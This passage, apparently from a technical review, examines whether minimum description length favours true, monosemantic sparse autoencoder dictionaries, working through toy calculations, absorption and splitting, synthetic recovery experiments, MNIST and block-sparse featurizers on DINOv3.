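This is slightly shorter than the exclusive code, although L0 is higher because both latents fire on birds. L0 is the average number of active latents per input, so here it is the share of inputs that contain an animal plus the share that contain a bird, or 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Ayonrinde and colleagues mistakenly use the probability of "bird" given "animal" as the second term, which would make L0 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. Correcting this doesn't change which dictionary is sparser.

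They say that the parent-and-child code is always shorter. That is correct as long as both birds and other animals occur, but the saving comes from the order of sending, not from the two directions. Encoding "animal" and "bird" separately, as the usual entropy count does, takes H(0.2) + H(0.05) = 1.008 bits, which is more than the exclusive latents take. The exclusive latents can also be sent in order. If the sender reports "bird" first and mentions "generic animal" only when "bird" is off, the code again takes 0.884 bits, with an L0 of 0.20.

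The saving is also tiny for rare concepts. If animals and birds were a hundred times rarer, at 0.2% and 0.05% of tokens, the parent-and-child code would save about one bit per million tokens. These rates are realistic, since the average latent in the GPT-2 dictionary discussed earlier fires on 0.26% of tokens. The bit count would therefore be a very weak argument for a researcher who wants parent and child latents because people think in those terms.

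Dorrell proves that under the usual SAE penalty on the sum of latent strengths, an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that fires only while another is active, unless the two directions are identical. For example, if a "dog" latent fires on every labrador, an optimal dictionary can't also have a "labrador" latent with a different direction. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 against a condition that such pairs break. On the kind of text used for training, no pair broke it.

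Training can remove the overlap through feature absorption, in which the general latent stops firing where a specific one does. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that stays off for "Lily" because another latent covers that name. *A is for Absorption* (2024) represents the degree of absorption by a number δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and proves that the sparsity penalty falls as δ rises.

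In the bird example, this means that "animal" fires on birds with strength 1 − δ, and "bird" takes over the missing part by pointing in the direction b + δa. The reconstruction is still a + b. If a and b are perpendicular and every direction has length one, the sum of the strengths on a bird falls steadily. The bit count, with each latent encoded separately, rises before it falls:

| Absorption | Sum of strengths on a bird | Latents active on a bird | Bits per input |
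|---|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 2.00 | 2 | 1.008 |
| Half (δ = 0.5) | 1.62 | 2 | 1.171 |
| Full (δ = 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.896 |

Half absorption takes the most bits because the strength of "animal" already shows whether the animal is a bird, and the "bird" latent repeats that information. (This assumes the rounding is fine enough to distinguish 0.5 from 1.) Counting bits would therefore discourage partial absorption, which the usual penalty rewards. But it favours full absorption over the natural-looking pair of "animal" and "bird", unless the code uses the hierarchy.

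Ayonrinde and colleagues say that the encoder and decoder would need the hierarchy built in, because otherwise it would be hard to identify which latents depend on which. Researchers have since built such SAEs, though mainly to counter splitting and absorption. For instance, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds explicit parent-child relationships into the SAE and says that this makes the latents easier to interpret and the computation more efficient.

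### Why the totals differ

The two dictionaries in each comparison carry the same information, because the latents that fire in either one determine which fire in the other. If the sender encoded all the latents jointly and optimally, both dictionaries would take the same number of bits.

| Case | Dictionary | L0 | Bits, each latent separately | Bits, all latents jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
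| | Three exclusive latents | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| A and B together on 5% | Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| | Three exclusive latents | 0.15 | 0.859 | 0.848 |
| Animals and birds | Exclusive latents | 0.20 | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| | Parent and child | 0.25 | 1.008 | 0.884 |

In general, the separate entropies add up to

Σᵢ H(zᵢ) = H(z₁, …, z_D) + T

where zᵢ is the value of latent i, the first term on the right is the joint entropy, and T is the total correlation, which measures how much the latents reveal about one another. T is zero if the latents are independent and positive otherwise. Since the joint entropy is the same for both dictionaries in a comparison, the one with the shorter code is simply the one whose latents are less dependent.

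When A and B are independent, the two-latent dictionary has T = 0 and no dictionary can do better. Exclusive latents are always dependent, because when one is on the others must be off, but this dependence is weak for rare features. When A and B occur together on 5% of inputs, the two-latent dictionary wastes 0.090 bits on their correlation, while the exclusive dictionary wastes only 0.012.

So the preference for one dictionary over the other comes from the rule that each latent must have its own code. Ayonrinde and colleagues derive this rule from independent additivity, but they relax it for trees, where a child's code may depend on its parent.

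That exception makes the result depend on what the researcher counts as a unit. Someone could group the three exclusive latents for A and B, sending first whether any of them is on and then which one. With independent features, this takes 0.938 bits, the same as the two-latent dictionary, so the penalty for splitting disappears. The group isn't obviously harder to read than a tree, since it amounts to one feature with three possible values. To use bits as an argument against splitting, a researcher needs a reason to allow trees but not groups like this one, and Ayonrinde and colleagues accept some grouped decoders.

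Whether minimum description length favours independent or redundant latents depends on the code. Zemel and Hinton arranged hidden units in an imaginary space and encouraged their activities to form a bump of a standard shape, so the sender only has to transmit the position of the bump's centre. Many neighbouring units are active together, which makes them highly dependent, but the code is still short.

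### Statistical independence and meaning

Researchers studying perception have long looked for codes with independent parts. In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) explain why such a code might help an animal. To tell whether an event reliably predicts a reward or a punishment, the animal has to know how often the event happens overall. If the parts of its sensory code are independent, it can calculate how often any combination of them occurs from their separate frequencies, without keeping a record of each combination.

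Barlow and colleagues also proved that giving a code more capacity can lower its entropy. Adding a third latent does this in the example where A and B occur together on 5% of inputs, reducing the total from 0.938 to 0.859 bits.

One experiment started with a standard 7-bit code for keyboard characters and repeatedly recoded the bits in pairs, triples and so on to lower the entropy. The procedure doesn't require a bit to stand for something a person would recognise, such as vowels or capital letters.

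The bit count for SAEs has the same limitation. Suppose thunder and lightning each appear in 10% of inputs, and appear together in 5%. The MDL criterion selects latents for "thunder without lightning", "lightning without thunder" and "both", because these take fewer bits than one latent for each concept. Someone who wants to know whether the model has represented thunder must check two latents instead of one, even though occurring together doesn't make thunder and lightning any less distinct as concepts.

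The preferred dictionary can also change with the dataset, even when the concepts stay the same. Two latents give the shorter code for text where thunder and lightning are independent, but three do for text about storms. Dorrell's experiments suggest that relations between real latents also change with the dataset. The GPT-2 SAE that passed the pairwise test on familiar text failed it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words rarely fires on English text but fires widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent fires. Counting bits on one dataset may therefore select a dictionary that isn't the best for another.

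Trained SAEs show some sign of exclusive latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares prompts containing a noun with the same prompts after adding an adjective, and studies the latents that switch off. If an SAE had separate latents for the noun alone and for the combination, adding the adjective would switch off the noun-alone latent. Automated explanations tended to score slightly worse for the latents that switched off than for those that stayed on, but the tendency was weak. Latents could also switch off for other reasons, such as no longer being among the K strongest.

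Independence is still a fair guide to meaning, because two features that vary separately in the data often have separate causes, and a reader can consider each without the other. It works less well for related concepts, and most concepts are related. Hierarchies, synonyms, and concepts from the same topic are statistically dependent, and the bit count penalizes each dependence as redundancy.

### Ties between explanations

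L0 only counts whole latents, so two ways of writing the same activation can easily tie. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁, for some number α. Then

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

Each side uses two latents and gives the same vector. (The example ignores the usual rule that directions have length one; enforcing it would only rescale the strengths.) If f₂ and f₃ have different labels, the same activation has two explanations with the same L0 and reconstruction error.

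Counting magnitude bits can break the tie. With α = 3, the left side uses f₁ at strength 1 and the right side uses it at strength 4. If f₁ has strength 1 half the time it fires and strength 4 one time in sixteen, encoding strength 1 takes one bit and encoding strength 4 takes four. If everything else is equal, the explanation f₁ + f₂ is three bits shorter.

But the latents may not fire equally often. If f₂ fires on one input in 10,000 and f₃ on one in 1,000, identifying f₂ takes about 3.3 more bits, which is enough to reverse the choice. Minimum description length would then favor the explanation with the unusual strength because f₃ is more common.

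The frequencies also depend on the choice they are supposed to settle. Suppose f₁ fires only on this kind of activation. If the encoder always uses f₁ + f₂, strength 1 is certain and takes no bits, and f₃ never fires. If it always uses the other side, strength 4 is certain and f₂ never fires. The total number of bits is the same in both cases. The bit count can break the tie only if the latents also fire on other activations and those uses make one of the strengths or latents more common.

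The sum of the strengths would also work as a score. It is 2 on one side and 5 on the other, and basic SAEs already minimise it in training. Description length has the advantage of replacing L0, whereas the sum would be a third criterion alongside L0 and the error. That tidiness is a reasonable argument for using description length, but it doesn't show that the shorter explanation is the true one.

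The example from a real network comes from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 16, three latents approximately satisfy f₃ = f₂ − αf₁ with α = 0.01. The automated labels for f₁ and f₂ are about symbols, while the label for f₃ is about expressing inability. The activation f₁ + f₂ therefore seems to be entirely about symbols or partly about inability, depending on which pair of latents describes it.

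But a coefficient of 0.01 makes f₂ and f₃ almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9999. The two explanations use f₁ at strengths 1 and 1.01, so f₁ plays practically no part in the example. Swapping f₂ for f₃ without adjusting f₁ would add a squared error of only 0.0001. The example therefore shows that two near-duplicate latents have different labels.

Magnitude bits can't resolve this case either, because strengths of 1 and 1.01 will usually round to the same value at the precisions used for these counts and so take the same number of bits. The choice would then depend on which of f₂ and f₃ fires more often.

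The labels may differ because both are right. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same input, even when the reconstruction is exact. One Gemma latent could fire on symbols and the other on phrases such as "I can't". Context would then determine which one the encoder activates, and a researcher who swapped one for the other would be applying a label outside the context where it holds.

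This seems unusual, however. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared latents from two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. Among pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, that similarity explained 87% of the variation in how similarly they fired. Latents as close as the two in Gemma would normally fire on much the same inputs.

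The other explanation is that at least one label is wrong, which happens fairly often. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), automated explanations for SAEs with 32,768 latents had an average score of 0.72, and a quarter scored below 0.62. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found incorrect labels among the latents that were best at particular classification tasks. A wrong label has to be replaced with a better one. Choosing the latent that gives a shorter code doesn't fix the problem, because that latent's label may be the wrong one.

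Near-duplicate latents are a real problem, and the bit count handles them better than L0 does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of the total strength were more likely to have near-copies and were also less interpretable. Suppose a latent fires on 10% of inputs, and a second dictionary replaces it with two latents in the same direction, each firing on a different half of those inputs. L0 and the error don't change, but the bit count rises from 0.469 to 0.573 because the sender has to report which copy fired.

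With 32 copies, each firing would take about five extra bits. If the dozens of latents for the letter "P" all had the same direction, the MDL criterion would therefore favor merging them, while merging would not change L0. If their directions differ, merging them adds some error, and the choice depends on whether the merged latent can still meet the tolerance and how many more active latents that requires.

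## Does the shortest code recover features that are known in advance?

Researchers can make artificial activations by choosing a set of directions, switching on a few at a time and adding them up. These directions are called the true features, and the ones a dictionary learns are called latents. Because the right dictionary is known, researchers can check whether the shortest code leads to it. The first experiment of this kind was encouraging, but in later ones a dictionary whose latents mix true features did better under some conditions.

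### Total information and the number of features

A short research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* suggests defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". It addresses the practical problem of having to choose the number of latents in dictionary learning, where choosing too many may split one true feature into several.

The note writes the activations as a product, A = SD. Each row of S holds the strengths for one activation, and each row of D holds the direction of one latent. A wider dictionary makes D longer, but it can also make S sparser and therefore cheaper to send. The "total information" combines the two:

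1. Sort the entries of S into 100 bins by size, and record the share of entries in each bin.
2. Charge each entry −log₂ of its bin's share, and add up the charges.
3. Do the same for D, and add the two totals.

Unlike the count that Ayonrinde and colleagues later proposed, this one includes the dictionary and uses one histogram for all latents instead of one for each. With a shared histogram, even a latent that never fires takes bits to encode, because the sender uses the average number of bits for each of its zeros.

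An invented example shows why the right width should give the shortest code. Suppose there are 64 features in 32 dimensions, each input contains three of them, and each strength takes 5 bits. With the right dictionary, each activation takes 64 × H(3/64) ≈ 17.5 bits to identify the nonzero entries and 15 bits for their strengths, or 32.5 in total. A dictionary with 64 extra latents that never fire takes 35.5 bits, and its D is twice as long. A dictionary of only 32 latents can rebuild every activation exactly, but it generally needs all 32 to do so, which takes 160 bits for the strengths alone.

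Anthropic's researchers randomly projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions and tried to recover them. They alternated between finding sparse strengths for the current directions and readjusting the directions to fit those strengths, instead of using an SAE. They varied the width and the sparsity penalty, then plotted the mean squared error against the total information. Dictionaries with the true number of latents formed the frontier of the plot, and the solutions turned back, or "bounced", at that width.

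The dictionaries with the true number of latents also had the best recovery score. This score comes from *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 report by the AI research company Conjecture. The score is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, averaged over the true features. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true feature.

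Surplus latents don't affect the recovery score, so it can't determine the width by itself. Conjecture trained SAEs on 512 features in 256 dimensions, and dictionaries from one to eight times the true size recovered the features almost completely. Total information gives a reason for choosing a width near the true size. Conjecture also found that reconstruction error was a poor guide to recovery, because an SAE with too weak a sparsity penalty could have a low error and still miss the features.

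Anthropic's researchers asked readers to treat the results in their note like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. They expected to change the exact measure, and they had seen bounces only in synthetic data. They wrote that finding a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

Later that year, some of the same researchers tried using total information to evaluate SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. Bricken and colleagues report that it did not generally correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed. An SAE with hundreds of active latents and a low error could have a lower total than a sparser, less accurate one. The MDL criterion only compares SAEs within the same error tolerance, so this was not a direct test of it. But the result was discouraging enough that they relied on other checks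 instead, including reading the latents.

### When too few latents can fire

The experiments on L0 in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) started with five features in perpendicular directions. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned the features perfectly.

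They then initialized an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first feature's direction, with a negative sign when the correlation was negative. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

A larger version had 50 features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still right. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same L0. A researcher who plotted error against L0 would therefore reject the true dictionary.

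Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain this with two features that always have strength 1. The first occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. If only one latent can fire, the true dictionary reconstructs only half of each combined activation, and its average error is 0.4. A latent that mixes the two directions in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 is slightly wrong on both kinds of input, but its average error is 0.154.

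We can also count bits for this example, this time letting both latents fire when they need to:

| Latents in use | Error | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature; second feature | 0 | 1.2 | 1.693 |
| First feature alone; both together | 0 | 0.8 | 1.942 |
| One mixture of the two | 0.154 | 0.8 | 1.522 |

The mixture fires at one strength for the first feature alone and at another for the pair, so its total includes 0.8 bits for magnitude. If no error is allowed, L0 favours the second dictionary, while the MDL criterion selects the true one. But if the tolerance is 0.2, the MDL criterion selects the mixture.

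The MDL criterion can choose L0 at a given width, but its choice depends on the tolerance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it can't make this choice, because it needs SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. Suppose the tolerance is 3 in the 50-feature model. By the simple upper bound with 7 bits per strength, the SAE with five active latents takes 63 bits and the correct SAE, with eleven, takes 139. The criterion therefore selects the first, in which every latent is wrong. At a tolerance close to zero, it selects the correct one.

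Another proposed signal is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. Latents that have absorbed parts of the same feature point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest when latents mix features least. In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at the true L0.

They also tried this on SAEs with 32,768 latents for two small language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that use only a few latents worked best at about the same L0. Most of the public SAEs they looked up have an L0 below 100. But for one Gemma layer, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so this measure is better for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one.

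Starting training with too low an L0 can cause errors that persist after L0 is corrected. When L0 rose from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, many of the SAE's latents stayed wrong, but when L0 fell from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the right features.

### The price of one concept per latent

Mencattini and colleagues treat such mixing as a third quantity, to be weighed against L0 and error. They define the polysemanticity of a dictionary as

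P = average over latents of (1 − c²)

where c is the latent's cosine similarity with the true concept it matches best. A latent that points exactly along one concept contributes 0, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. A dictionary with one latent of each kind has P = 0.25. P measures only mixing, so a dictionary of a hundred copies of one concept still scores a perfect 0.

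Their most general theorem is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the smallest L0 achievable at a given error, or the smallest error achievable at a given L0. This is because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't be better than the best of a larger set that contains it. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, but it applies equally to any other restriction on the SAEs, however arbitrary. The theorem doesn't show that requiring monosemantic latents ever raises the smallest achievable L0 or error.

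To find out when they do, Mencattini and colleagues make four simplifying assumptions:

- The concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and each is either absent or present with strength 1.
- The SAE has no offsets.
- In a monosemantic SAE, the encoder and decoder use the same directions. (They prove that this one loses nothing.)
- Every latent is a plain sum of concepts, so that a reconstruction either contains a concept fully or omits it.

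The squared error is then just the number of concepts that the reconstruction wrongly omits or adds. A good monosemantic dictionary never adds an absent concept. For each concept that is present, it either uses a latent, which adds 1 to L0, or omits the concept, which adds 1 to the error. Averaged over inputs, this gives

error + L0 = average number of concepts present

Mencattini and colleagues write the left side as D + R, where D is distortion and R is rate. A dictionary with mixed latents can do better because one active latent can represent two concepts.

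Suppose there are three concepts: thunder, lightning and snow. Thunder occurs alone on 3% of inputs, lightning alone on 3%, and snow alone on 16%. Thunder and lightning occur together on 10%, thunder and snow on 1%, and lightning and snow on 1%. All three never occur together. Thunder and lightning are then each present on 14% of inputs and snow on 18%, so an input contains 0.46 concepts on average.

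A dictionary with only two latents has to leave something out. If it has one latent for thunder and one for snow, it misses lightning, which gives an error of 0.14, and its L0 is 0.32. If it instead has a merged latent that fires when thunder and lightning occur together, it misses each of them when it occurs without the other. The error is then lower, at 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.08, and so is L0, at 0.28.

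The general condition for merging to give a lower error here is

p(TL) + p(TLS) > p(T) + p(TS)

where each p is the probability of exactly the concepts named by their initials. With these numbers, 0.10 + 0 is greater than 0.03 + 0.01. The left side is how often thunder occurs with lightning, and the right side is how often it occurs without. So merging reduces the error when more than half of the inputs with thunder also contain lightning.

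This is why Mencattini and colleagues attribute mixing to co-occurrence instead of correlation. Two concepts that each occur on 60% of inputs meet the condition even if they are independent. Two concepts that each occur on 1% of inputs, and together on 0.4%, coincide 40 times as often as they would by chance but don't meet the condition. The distinction matters less for rare concepts, since they can only meet the condition if they are strongly correlated.

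The most general proof in *Sparse but Wrong* also requires only that features co-occur. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the correlation to zero in their five-feature model, the latents did not mix, even with L0 too low. The likely reason is that trained SAEs normally have a fixed offset, which both sets of proofs leave out. If an SAE often omits a feature, the offset can add the average missing amount to every input's reconstruction. Adding some of that feature to another latent then helps only if the missing amount tends to be above average when that latent fires, which requires correlation. This would also explain the negative components.

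The relation between error and L0 also shows how much L0 must increase to avoid the merger. The merged dictionary has an error of 0.08. A monosemantic dictionary can only omit whole concepts, and omitting even the rarest raises the error to 0.14. To get the error down to 0.08, it has to represent all three concepts, which takes a third latent and raises L0 from 0.28 to 0.46. The frontier for monosemantic dictionaries is a staircase because their error can only change in such jumps.

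Mencattini and colleagues tested the trade-off by training SAEs on 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, with an average of about 0.6 concepts per input. They allowed one to eight active latents, added a penalty on mixing, weighted from 0 to 100, and repeated the training with seven random seeds. Reducing polysemanticity raised the error at a given number of active latents, and required more active latents to reach a given error.

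Six dimensions allow only six perpendicular directions, so the trade-off doesn't depend on that assumption. But this also makes the cause of the trade-off less clear. If the 20 concepts are equally common and independent, only about 12% of inputs contain more than one, so the overlap between the concepts' directions may account for much of the trade-off.

### The same comparison in bits

Mencattini and colleagues use L0 as the rate, so their results might not apply to the MDL criterion. The general theorem does apply, because restricting the set of options can never lower the minimum, for any measure. Requiring monosemantic latents therefore can't make the shortest code shorter.

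The clearest case is two concepts that always occur together, with probability p. A merged latent takes H(p) bits and two separate latents take 2H(p). At p = 0.1, that is 0.469 bits against 0.938, while L0 is 0.1 against 0.2. Merging halves both. (In this extreme case it is hard to call merging a mistake, since the activations contain no evidence that there are two concepts.)

For thunder, lightning and snow, which are clearly separate, four dictionaries compare as follows:

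| Latents | Error | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunder; snow | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.264 |
| Thunder with lightning; snow | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1.149 |
| Thunder; lightning; snow | 0 | 0.46 | 1.849 |
| Thunder without lightning; lightning without thunder; both; snow | 0 | 0.36 | 1.634 |

The MDL criterion selects the merged dictionary at a tolerance of 0.1 and the one with four latents when no error is allowed. It doesn't select the true dictionary in either case, and neither does L0.

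Counting bits does help when concepts coincide less often, as in the earlier toy model of splitting. If thunder and lightning still occurred on 14% of inputs each but coincided on fewer than about 4.6%, the bit count would favour the true dictionary over the one with four latents, while L0 would not. The MDL criterion therefore favours the true dictionary in more cases than L0 does, but it still favours the wrong one when a pair of concepts often occurs together.

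The simple relation between error and L0 no longer holds when bits replace L0, and this affects rare concepts. Suppose a monosemantic dictionary is allowed an extra error of 0.1. It could omit one concept that occurs on 10% of inputs, or ten concepts that occur on 1% each. L0 falls by 0.1 either way, but the bit count falls by 0.469 in the first case and by 0.808 in the second, because each occurrence of a rare concept takes more bits to report. The MDL criterion would therefore omit the ten rare concepts. A researcher looking for something unusual in a network, such as a rarely used but dangerous ability, would probably rather omit the common one.

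### How the 2023 and 2026 results can both hold

Anthropic found the best trade-off at the true number of features, while Mencattini and colleagues found that latents that mix features can give a shorter code than the true ones. These results are compatible because mixing shortens the code only under certain conditions, which Anthropic's data probably didn't meet.

The note doesn't specify how its researchers chose which entries of the sparse vectors were nonzero. If they chose at random, as seems likely, no two features occurred together especially often. In the invented example with three of 64 features present, each pair occurs together on about 0.15% of inputs, two-thirds of the rate for independent features. When one feature is present, any particular other feature is present only 3% of the time, far below the 50% that makes merging worthwhile in the three-concept example. The same set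 of notes lists correlated features as one concern about dictionary learning.

Conjecture tried to include correlations in its synthetic data, but it drew correlated firing probabilities once and then switched each feature on independently, so the presence of one feature gave no information about another. Its good recovery results therefore don't show that SAEs can separate features that tend to occur together.

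Anthropic's search also included dictionaries with a latent for every feature, and it varied the sparsity penalty, so some of its dictionaries could use as many latents as the data needed. In the thunder example, merging gives the shorter code at a tolerance of 0.1 partly because a dictionary of two latents has no latent left for a third concept. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a similar case, an SAE with 25 latents for 50 features. Its latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

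The general theorem is consistent with Anthropic's result, since it shows only that monosemantic latents can't reduce the description length. When features rarely occur together and the dictionary has room for all of them, monosemantic latents can also leave the description length unchanged.

An obvious next experiment is to repeat Anthropic's search on features that often occur together. If the thunder calculation is a good guide, the bounce should appear at the wrong width. With a small allowed error, that width would be too small, because merged latents replace separate ones. It could be too large if almost no error is allowed, because each common pair gets its own latent, although the extra bits needed to describe the longer dictionary would limit this.

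### Crowded features and loose tolerances

Even without correlations, the shortest code can miss the true features when there are too many of them for the number of dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on an average input, and set the SAEs' width and L0 to the true values. Three of the most widely used designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features on one version of the data.

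A rough calculation shows that the MDL criterion is unlikely to favor the true features at that accuracy. If the features are equally common, encoding which of the 3,200 are present takes about 175 bits, and encoding their strengths takes additional bits. By the rate–distortion formula used earlier for raw activations, sending the 100 numbers directly with an error of 30% of the variance takes at most 100 × ½ log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 87 bits. The true dictionary can give the shorter code only if the allowed error is below about 9% of the variance.

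In the invented example with 64 features in 32 dimensions, the true dictionary has the advantage much sooner. At an error of 30%, sending the 32 numbers directly takes up to 28 bits. Identifying the three features takes 17.5 bits, and encoding their strengths at that accuracy takes only a few more. Whether the shortest code uses the true features therefore depends on how crowded they are and how often they occur together.

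No one knows how crowded the features of a real language model are. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to imitate one by putting 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features have very unequal frequencies, are weakly correlated, and form hierarchies in which a child can be present only if its parent is. On average, 34 are present at once. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

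None of the trained SAE designs recovered the features perfectly, and those that reconstructed best did not learn the best latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries so that the first latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, matched the true features best but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed well by exploiting the small overlaps between feature directions, without learning the features.

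This is a problem for any criterion that first excludes inaccurate SAEs. At the same width, L0 and precision, the simple upper bound gives both designs the same number of bits, so a tolerance between their errors would exclude the Matryoshka SAE and keep the Matching Pursuit SAE. The Matryoshka SAE could meet the tolerance by using more active latents, but this would make its code longer. The MDL criterion would therefore still choose the Matching Pursuit SAE, whose dictionary matches the true features less well.

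## Dictionaries trained on digits and on a vision model

The main tests of the MDL criterion on real data used handwritten digits and the activations of a vision model. Real data doesn't come with a list of true features, so the researchers had to find other ways to judge the dictionaries with the shortest description length.

### Strokes from handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They varied the width and L0 and followed the selection procedure described earlier, with an error of 0.0150 on test images and about 5 bits for each active latent's strength. Each latent's direction is an image of 784 pixels, so they could look at it directly.

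| SAE | What the latents look like | What takes the most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, many latents active | Small fragments of digits, or patterns like those from PCA | The strengths |
| In between | Longer strokes that several digits share | Neither dominates |
| Wide, few latents active | Nearly whole digits, like images in the dataset | Identifying the active latents |

The SAE in between had the shortest code. Its stroke features are a plausible right answer, because people write digits in strokes. Hinton and Zemel had found something similar with images of curves, where the shortest total description used one group of units for each segment.

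Ayonrinde and colleagues compare their minimum to the "bounce" that Anthropic's researchers saw at the true width in synthetic data. But a small dataset can also produce a minimum. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and latents that copy them are of limited use for reconstructing new images, so L0 should fall more and more slowly as the dictionary widens. With 1,024 latents and 5 bits per strength, the simple upper bound starts to rise once doubling the width lowers L0 by less than about 6%. SAEs for language models train on billions of tokens, so they may not reach that point at any practical width.

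The small dataset also makes it harder to justify leaving out the dictionary's own bits. By the formula that Ramírez and Sapiro use, each latent's 784 numbers take about 6,200 bits, or 0.1 bits per training image. A thousand latents therefore add about 104 bits per image, as much as seven active latents at 15 bits each. Counting these bits would favour a narrower dictionary, whose latents might look more like fragments than strokes.

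Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that the code began to lengthen at about the width where some latents stopped firing, though they did not test this systematically. A latent that never fires has zero entropy, so the extra bits must come from the latents still in use. If the pattern holds elsewhere, counting unused latents would be a quick way to guess which width gives the shortest code.

The experiment provides little evidence about interpreting neural networks, because the SAEs reconstructed pixels rather than a network's activations. A direction in a language model can't be viewed as a picture, so a researcher has to infer its meaning from the inputs that make its latent fire. Ayonrinde and colleagues also judged the latents by eye, from a random sample at five levels of firing frequency, and did not ask people to rate them or predict when they would fire. Someone else might reasonably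 find a whole digit easier to name than a stroke.

### Replacing single directions with blocks

Fel and colleagues applied description length to the vision model DINOv3, mainly to choose how many directions each concept should have rather than how many latents a dictionary should have.

An SAE gives each latent one direction and one strength, but many concepts vary in several ways. A post about the work by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, gives the example of a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a pine. An SAE must use several latents to represent this variation.

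Curve orientation is a simpler case. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, each SAE latent for curves responds to a narrow range of angles, so many latents are needed to cover the full circle. Fel and colleagues found a single block of directions that responds to curves at every angle, with the angle determining the mix of directions. This suggests at least some feature splitting happens because an SAE has to divide a continuous range into pieces.

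Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, works like an SAE with its latents in groups:

1. The encoder computes b numbers for each of G blocks.
2. For each block, it computes the length of this list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). It keeps the k blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction in the active blocks by its number and adds up the results.

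For example, suppose one block's numbers are (3, −4) and another's are (4, 1). Their lengths are 5 and about 4.1, so if k is 1, the featurizer keeps both numbers in the first block and drops both in the second. With b = 1, the method becomes a TopK SAE, except that strengths can be negative. A decoder with blocks is one of the grouped decoders that Ayonrinde and colleagues consider compatible with independent additivity.

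Fel and colleagues tried three versions. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder without constraints. The Grassmannian version keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The group lasso version reduces the magnitude of each block's vector by a learned amount and drops the blocks that reach zero, so the number of active blocks can vary.

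They first tested these on artificial data with 128 factors in 128 dimensions. Half of the factors were single directions and half were shapes such as circles and spheres, and each input was the sum of four factors. On average, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a factor's contribution, depending on the version. A TopK SAE explained only about 53%, even though it could use several latents for each multidimensional factor. The data fits the assumptions behind blocks exactly, so the test shows that the method can find such factors when they exist, but not that real networks contain them.

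### How the bits favour blocks

On DINOv3, Fel and colleagues trained each version with 96 combinations of settings. The block sizes ranged from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. Explained variance rose whenever they increased any of these, so it couldn't determine the best block size. They therefore added up the bits needed for four things:

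- which blocks are active,
- the numbers in the active blocks,
- enough of the leftover error to bring it within the tolerance,
- the dictionary, divided by the number of activations.

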